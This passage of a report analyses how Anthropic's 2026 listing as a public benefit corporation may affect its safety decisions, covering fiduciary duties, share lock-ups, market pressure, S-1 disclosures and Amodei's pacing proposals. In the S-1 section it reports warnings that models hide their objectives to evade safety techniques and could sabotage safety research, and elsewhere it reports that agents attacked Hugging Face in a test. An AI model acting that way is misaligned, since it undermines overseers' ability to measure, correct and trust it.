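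A buyer would therefore need the board's agreement, and PBC law gives the board more freedom to refuse. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty, after the 1986 case that established it (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). *Drakes Landing* held that PBC directors do not have this duty.

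Suppose Anthropic's board had decided to sell the company and had offers of $1.7 trillion from a buyer with a poor safety record and $1.5 trillion from a more careful buyer. Directors of an ordinary company would generally have to take the higher offer. Anthropic's directors could take the lower one if they had weighed the interests properly, even though shareholders would get about $11 a share less.

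Shareholders could still ask a court to examine how the directors reached that decision. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the judge in *Drakes Landing* suggested a modified test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but dismissed the case without working out what the test would involve. A future court could use that test to examine a sale more closely, which would give shareholders more leverage than they have over everyday decisions.

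Gadinis told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter shows what PBC status is meant to prevent. Musk offered far more than advisers thought Twitter was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. That view may overstate the pressure on an ordinary board. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, keep blocking a takeover bid they considered too low. The duty to get the best price applies only once a board has decided to sell control. But an ordinary company's directors must still justify a refusal by its benefit to shareholders, while Anthropic's can also cite the buyer's approach to safety.

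### Should shareholders have more power?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School are sceptical about giving anyone the power to overrule investors for the sake of a mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept a separate board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. They conclude that this board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. When the paper appeared in May, Anthropic's investors could still remove the Trust with a large enough vote. Fried and Reiter thought the risk of a similar failure could explain why Anthropic had included this "kill switch".

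Public shareholders cannot overrule the Trust, because that power now belongs to the founders and employees. If Fried and Reiter are right about the danger, people who bought in the IPO took on more of it than earlier investors did. There is little experience to judge by, since Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that have ever set up guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

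Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who is also at Harvard, argued in 2020 that executives have strong incentives not to sacrifice profit for other people's benefit, and that weakening shareholders mostly makes executives less accountable to anyone. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, interviewed Tallarita about what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which partly answers the 2020 argument, but the founders and other executives do have one and make most of the decisions.

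Neither argument shows that giving shareholders more power would make Anthropic safer. They could use that power to demand faster releases, and the lawsuit over delay would be easier to win.

Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, would instead change company law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Anthropic already has a similar committee but may be free to weaken or abolish it. A legal requirement would prevent that and give shareholders a more definite duty to enforce than the duty to balance.

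## Can a share price affect safety decisions when shareholders lack votes?

Anthropic's share price can affect its safety decisions because the people who run the company care about the price, even though public shareholders can't outvote them. They own shares, pay their staff partly in shares and may have to sell more. There is no evidence so far that the price has changed a safety decision. Anthropic slowed some of its own work on 30 November 2026 and the shares rose, but this was an easy test because the company had just raised well over $100 billion.

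*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Jeremy Stein, 1989) explains why shareholders don't need votes to influence managers. In Stein's model, managers care about today's share price, for any reason, and investors judge the company by its current earnings. Managers then have a reason to raise earnings now by cutting spending that pays off slowly. Investors expect this and discount the earnings, but a manager who stopped would look worse than the others, so they all continue. Safety testing is an obvious thing to cut, since it costs money now and its main benefit is preventing accidents.

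### Staff who own shares

If a safety delay reduces expected revenue and the share price falls, everyone paid in shares becomes poorer. Staff who expect this may push less hard for delays. They may also side with the founders against the Trust, since their Class E shares give them a role in overruling it.

The rules on when staff can sell their shares also matter. Anthropic's lock-up ends in many steps, which MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists from the final prospectus.

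| Date | Shares released (up to) | Value at $121.04 (close on 3 December) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $38 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $37 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $37 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $43 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $43 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $206 billion |

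More shares become available for sale about every two weeks after each earnings report, until holders can sell all of them. The first batch belonged to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. Later batches include Class N shares, so they presumably cover business partners too. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that options and convertible notes would create.

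If the first 315 million shares are the 10% that staff could sell at once, current and former staff hold about 3.15 billion shares, or 17% of the company. That stake was worth roughly $258 billion at the close on 24 November and $381 billion nine days later, before subtracting the cost of exercising options.

An engineer with 50,000 shares who sold a tenth of them at $97 on the first day received $485,000. On 3 December, a 10% fall in the price would have cost the engineer about $545,000 on the remaining 45,000 shares. That is a lot to lose over a delay, although someone this rich can also afford to resign or speak up.

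There is some evidence that sale dates affect decisions. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that American companies held back research and other investment in years when more of the chief executive's shares were due to vest, or become free to sell. Boards had set those dates years earlier, so business conditions in the vesting year are unlikely to explain the pattern. The end of a lock-up is a similar date. But most Anthropic engineers don't decide budgets as chief executives do, and the founders could not take part in the first day's staff sales. They had already sold stock in the IPO, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) notes that the later fall in the share price could not change what they received.

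The prospect of an IPO did not stop some Anthropic staff from speaking publicly about AI risk. In September a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that two colleagues who stayed at the company then spoke out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers kept going. Marks's remark is evidence that money affects how fast companies move. That he made it publicly counts against the idea that owning shares keeps staff quiet, though the coming year of share sales will be a better test.

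A listing may also make leaving easier for the people who would object. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one and withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the stock market has fallen since they filed, which has little to do with their research, so he used those market movements to isolate the effect of listing. Later patents at the companies that listed were about 40% lower in quality, measured by how often other patents cited them. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive, although the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside.

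The finding about departures probably applies best to Anthropic, because the company depends on a fairly small number of researchers and many of them have just become rich. The study's other findings are harder to apply, because most of the companies in it went public in the 1980s and 1990s and were tiny by comparison, and because patents are a poor measure of safety research.

### The need to raise more money

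Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers roughly $900 billion over many years, so it will probably need more capital. To raise another $50 billion, for example, it would have to issue about 413 million shares at $121 each or 833 million at $60, and at the lower price the existing owners would give up about twice as much of the company. Executives who expect to raise money soon therefore have a reason to avoid anything that worries investors, including a pause.

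This pressure should be weak in 2027. Anthropic has far more cash than it owes its suppliers in the year to September, so it can choose when to raise more money from investors. Issuing more shares would not weaken the founders' control either. The pressure would grow if revenue stalled, which is also when delaying a new model would hurt most.

Anthropic also needed investors' money as a private company, and it loosened its safety promises during that time. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* follows the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause development if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a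 valuation of $380 billion.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets out the same dates and warns that they don't prove the valuation caused the change. Competition, or a sincere change of mind about what a pause by one company achieves, could have produced the same sequence. But a company can evidently weaken a safety promise without having public shareholders, so the question is how much pressure the listing adds to what private investors and rivals already applied.

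### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, earn more if Anthropic trains larger models sooner. If Anthropic slowed down, a supplier could offer it worse terms at the next contract renewal or sell its Anthropic stock, which would lower the share price.

In the short run a slowdown costs suppliers little, because Anthropic owes them for the capacity it has reserved. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models and could gain customers if Anthropic fell behind, while a chip designer like Nvidia mostly wants everyone to buy more chips.

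The suppliers' reactions to Amodei's September call for a slower pace fit this fairly well. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind backed the call within hours, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed. Nvidia still put $10 billion into the private placement in November, and Amodei published stronger proposals less than two weeks later. Huang's open disagreement therefore didn't stop Nvidia's investment or Amodei's proposals, though outsiders don't know what the companies say to each other in private.

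### Quarterly results and analysts' forecasts

Once a company is listed, analysts forecast its results each quarter, and its shares often fall if it misses the forecasts. Anthropic could raise its first-quarter revenue by releasing a model in March instead of April, or by serving paying customers with chips that a safety team wanted for tests.

Anthropic's first results as a listed company will cover the period to the end of 2026. They matter more than usual because, under the lock-up, holders of 1.7 billion shares will be able to sell from the second full trading day afterwards. Expectations are already high. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported an average price target of about $116 across five analysts who recommended buying, and the shares had passed that price two weeks later.

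*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a worthwhile project.

Listed companies also seem to invest less than private ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested nearly 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones less than 4%. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. This result applies poorly to Anthropic, because investors have so far paid high prices for AI companies that spend enormous sums. But they may be less patient about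 spending that slows a model down.

Two studies of workplace injuries are closer to the question because they concern safety itself. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found that injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. The companies with higher injury rates had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. Rates did not fall when the firms bought companies that were already private, so better management by the new owners is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

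These studies suggest that market pressure can affect safety decisions that shareholders never vote on. But shareholders at most of the companies studied could eventually have replaced the directors, and Anthropic's can't. The effect may come partly from executives' fear of losing their jobs and partly from concern for their pay and pride. The founders' votes greatly reduce that fear but don't affect the other motives, and the studies can't separate the two causes.

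### What did the S-1 tell investors about danger?

A listing can also change what a company says. If fear of lawsuits makes executives talk less, or more vaguely, about danger, the public and lawmakers have less reason to demand caution.

Before the S-1 appeared, it wasn't clear how Anthropic would describe existential risk in it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word the end of civilization as a risk factor. The State of AI argued that talking about existential risk had until then had little downside for Anthropic and had even helped its brand, but that its managers would be legally liable for how they described the risk in a prospectus.

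Anthropic did include the warning. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leaked September draft referred to existential risks. In the public version a month later, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

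Some of the other warnings Nolan found are more specific:

- AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Claude increasingly does Anthropic's research, including its safety research. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".
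- The whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic also told investors in the S-1 that it might give up profit, as it had when it held back its most capable model.

The plan to have Claude build its own successors, which Mowshowitz considers the core of the business, is one of the main risks. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic's June 2026 progress report, *When AI builds itself*, said its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It said full automation had not yet arrived and was not inevitable, and acknowledged that such automation might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

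Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his view, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He points out that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

He has a point about the extinction warning. *Anthropic files for IPO, could be biggest ever* (Rao, 2026) summarises it as a danger that arises if companies develop AI without adequate safeguards and oversight. A warning put that way lets a reader assume that Anthropic has them. The passages Nolan quotes also give no probability. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and an investor would surely want to know that. The charge is less fair to the warnings about models that hide their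 objectives, which are unusually frank for a company selling those models.

Amodei partly answered the charge about costs in November, when he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His reply doesn't explain the S-1's mild wording.

Lawyers don't seem to have silenced Anthropic's leaders elsewhere. Amodei published a long and alarming essay in September, when securities law still restricted what the company could say about its shares, and he published another within two weeks of the listing.

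### How could a listing make Anthropic safer?

Money from public investors makes Anthropic less dependent on any single backer. The IPO brought the company $91.6 billion, while the largest investments in the private placement were $10 billion each. A supplier that threatened to withhold its next investment unless Anthropic moved faster would have much less influence than in 2025.

*Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016), a study of 74,670 American natural gas projects, found that access to capital matters a lot for investment. When expensive new drilling opportunities appeared, private companies tended to sell them to listed ones instead of drilling themselves. Listing seems to give managers more freedom. But Anthropic could use that freedom to build more powerful models sooner, and it has a reason to hold back that the gas companies lacked.

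**Disclosure** helps outsiders check the company's claims. The S-1 made public the trust agreement and a description of weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and regular accounts will show whether the company can afford the caution it promises. The accounts may not show how much it spends on safety, because accounting rules don't require companies to separate safety spending from other research.

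The share price could reward caution. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says safety failures are a real investment risk that grows as AI agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. A failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. Investors who understood this would sell if Anthropic became careless.

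The share price encourages caution about ordinary failures, especially those that hurt Anthropic's own customers, much more than about the catastrophes that the Trust is supposed to guard against. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, which was about $2.2 trillion in total on 3 December. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion, most of the loss would fall on people who own no Anthropic stock, and the share price would not reflect that part.

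### Amodei's calls for a slower pace

Both before and after the listing, Amodei proposed slowing AI development, which could cost Anthropic money. His proposals are the closest thing to a real-world test of these pressures.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

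Anthropic committed to taking only one of the essay's three steps by itself, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, so his plan avoided most of the commercial losses from falling behind.

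OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*. Altman also called an OpenAI listing "ill-advised", according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. If he meant that a listing is incompatible with a slowdown, Anthropic was betting that the two are compatible. But Altman had also been holding out for a higher valuation, so safety may not have been his main reason.

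Critics questioned Anthropic's motives and its right to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to tell investors about a market of more than $30 trillion. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions in a race to build the biggest models may not be the best pitch to investors. On that view, a slowdown could help the share price.

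Anthropic released a stronger version of its Opus model less than two weeks after the essay. This didn't break a promise, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress, but it does show how little the September commitment required Anthropic to give up.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. Anthropic also acted alone on several of these, in steps that Parekh summarises.

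| Proposed rule for all leading companies | What Anthropic did alone |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Started working with them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | A 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work |
| No training or release of models whose safeguards lag behind | Put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better misuse filters |

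Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. Mowshowitz concluded in October that, apart from the evaluators, the company would slow down only if its rivals did. These steps show he was partly wrong. Still, Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

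Anthropic has not published what the steps will cost, but its revenue growth, 45% in the third quarter, gives a rough upper estimate for the six-week delay. If growth continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, releasing every model six weeks late would lower later revenue by about 16%, or nearly $4 billion in a quarter that would otherwise have brought in $24 billion. The true cost is probably much smaller, because existing models also win customers. The pause on releases could cost more, since it has no end date.

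Some safety researchers think this isn't nearly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

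After the news, the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, adding roughly $130 billion to Anthropic's fully diluted valuation, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. They had gained nearly 12% over the previous two sessions, so some of the rise may have been unrelated to the essay. Investors may also have seen six weeks as trivial, or expected new laws to burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

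The rise is good evidence that investors don't automatically punish a safety measure, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to an expensive one. Anthropic had just raised all the money it needed for the next year and had no quarterly results to defend. A harder test would be a six-month delay during a weak quarter, while OpenAI was releasing a better model.

### What happened at other mission-led companies?

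In 2021 Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, with about 99% of the votes cast in favour. Investors evidently didn't mind the legal form at a profitable company, but the conversion required no expensive sacrifice, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would react to one.

The insurer Lemonade, which went public as a PBC in 2020, gives part of its leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose. It kept giving away around $2 million a year after its shares fell by more than 90% from their early 2021 peak. These gifts were only about half a percent of its revenue in 2023, so Lemonade's case shows that a mission can survive a collapse in the share price when the mission costs little. Delaying a leading AI model would cost Anthropic a far larger proportion of its revenue.

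Jay Ritter's figures on technology companies with several classes of shares, which Lichtenberg says go back to 1980, suggest that investors will pay well for shares in companies whose founders they can't remove. Those founders can probably ignore a bad quarter more easily than other executives, but the figures can't show whether this made them more careful.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is the most worrying precedent. It listed in 2015 at $16 a share as a certified B Corp, a private certification for companies that meet social and environmental standards. By the spring of 2017 the shares had fallen to around $11, and an investment firm with about 2% of the stock publicly demanded changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive that May and cut more than a fifth of its jobs within two months. The certifying body required Etsy to become a PBC to remain a B Corp, but Etsy gave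 up its certification at the end of the year instead.

An investor with 2% of Anthropic could not threaten the founders in the same way, because Etsy, unlike Anthropic, gave shareholders ordinary votes and had no trust electing its directors. A low share price would still make Anthropic's stock less useful for paying staff and raising money, and a board that wanted to keep its researchers might then cut costs or speed up releases without any shareholder asking.
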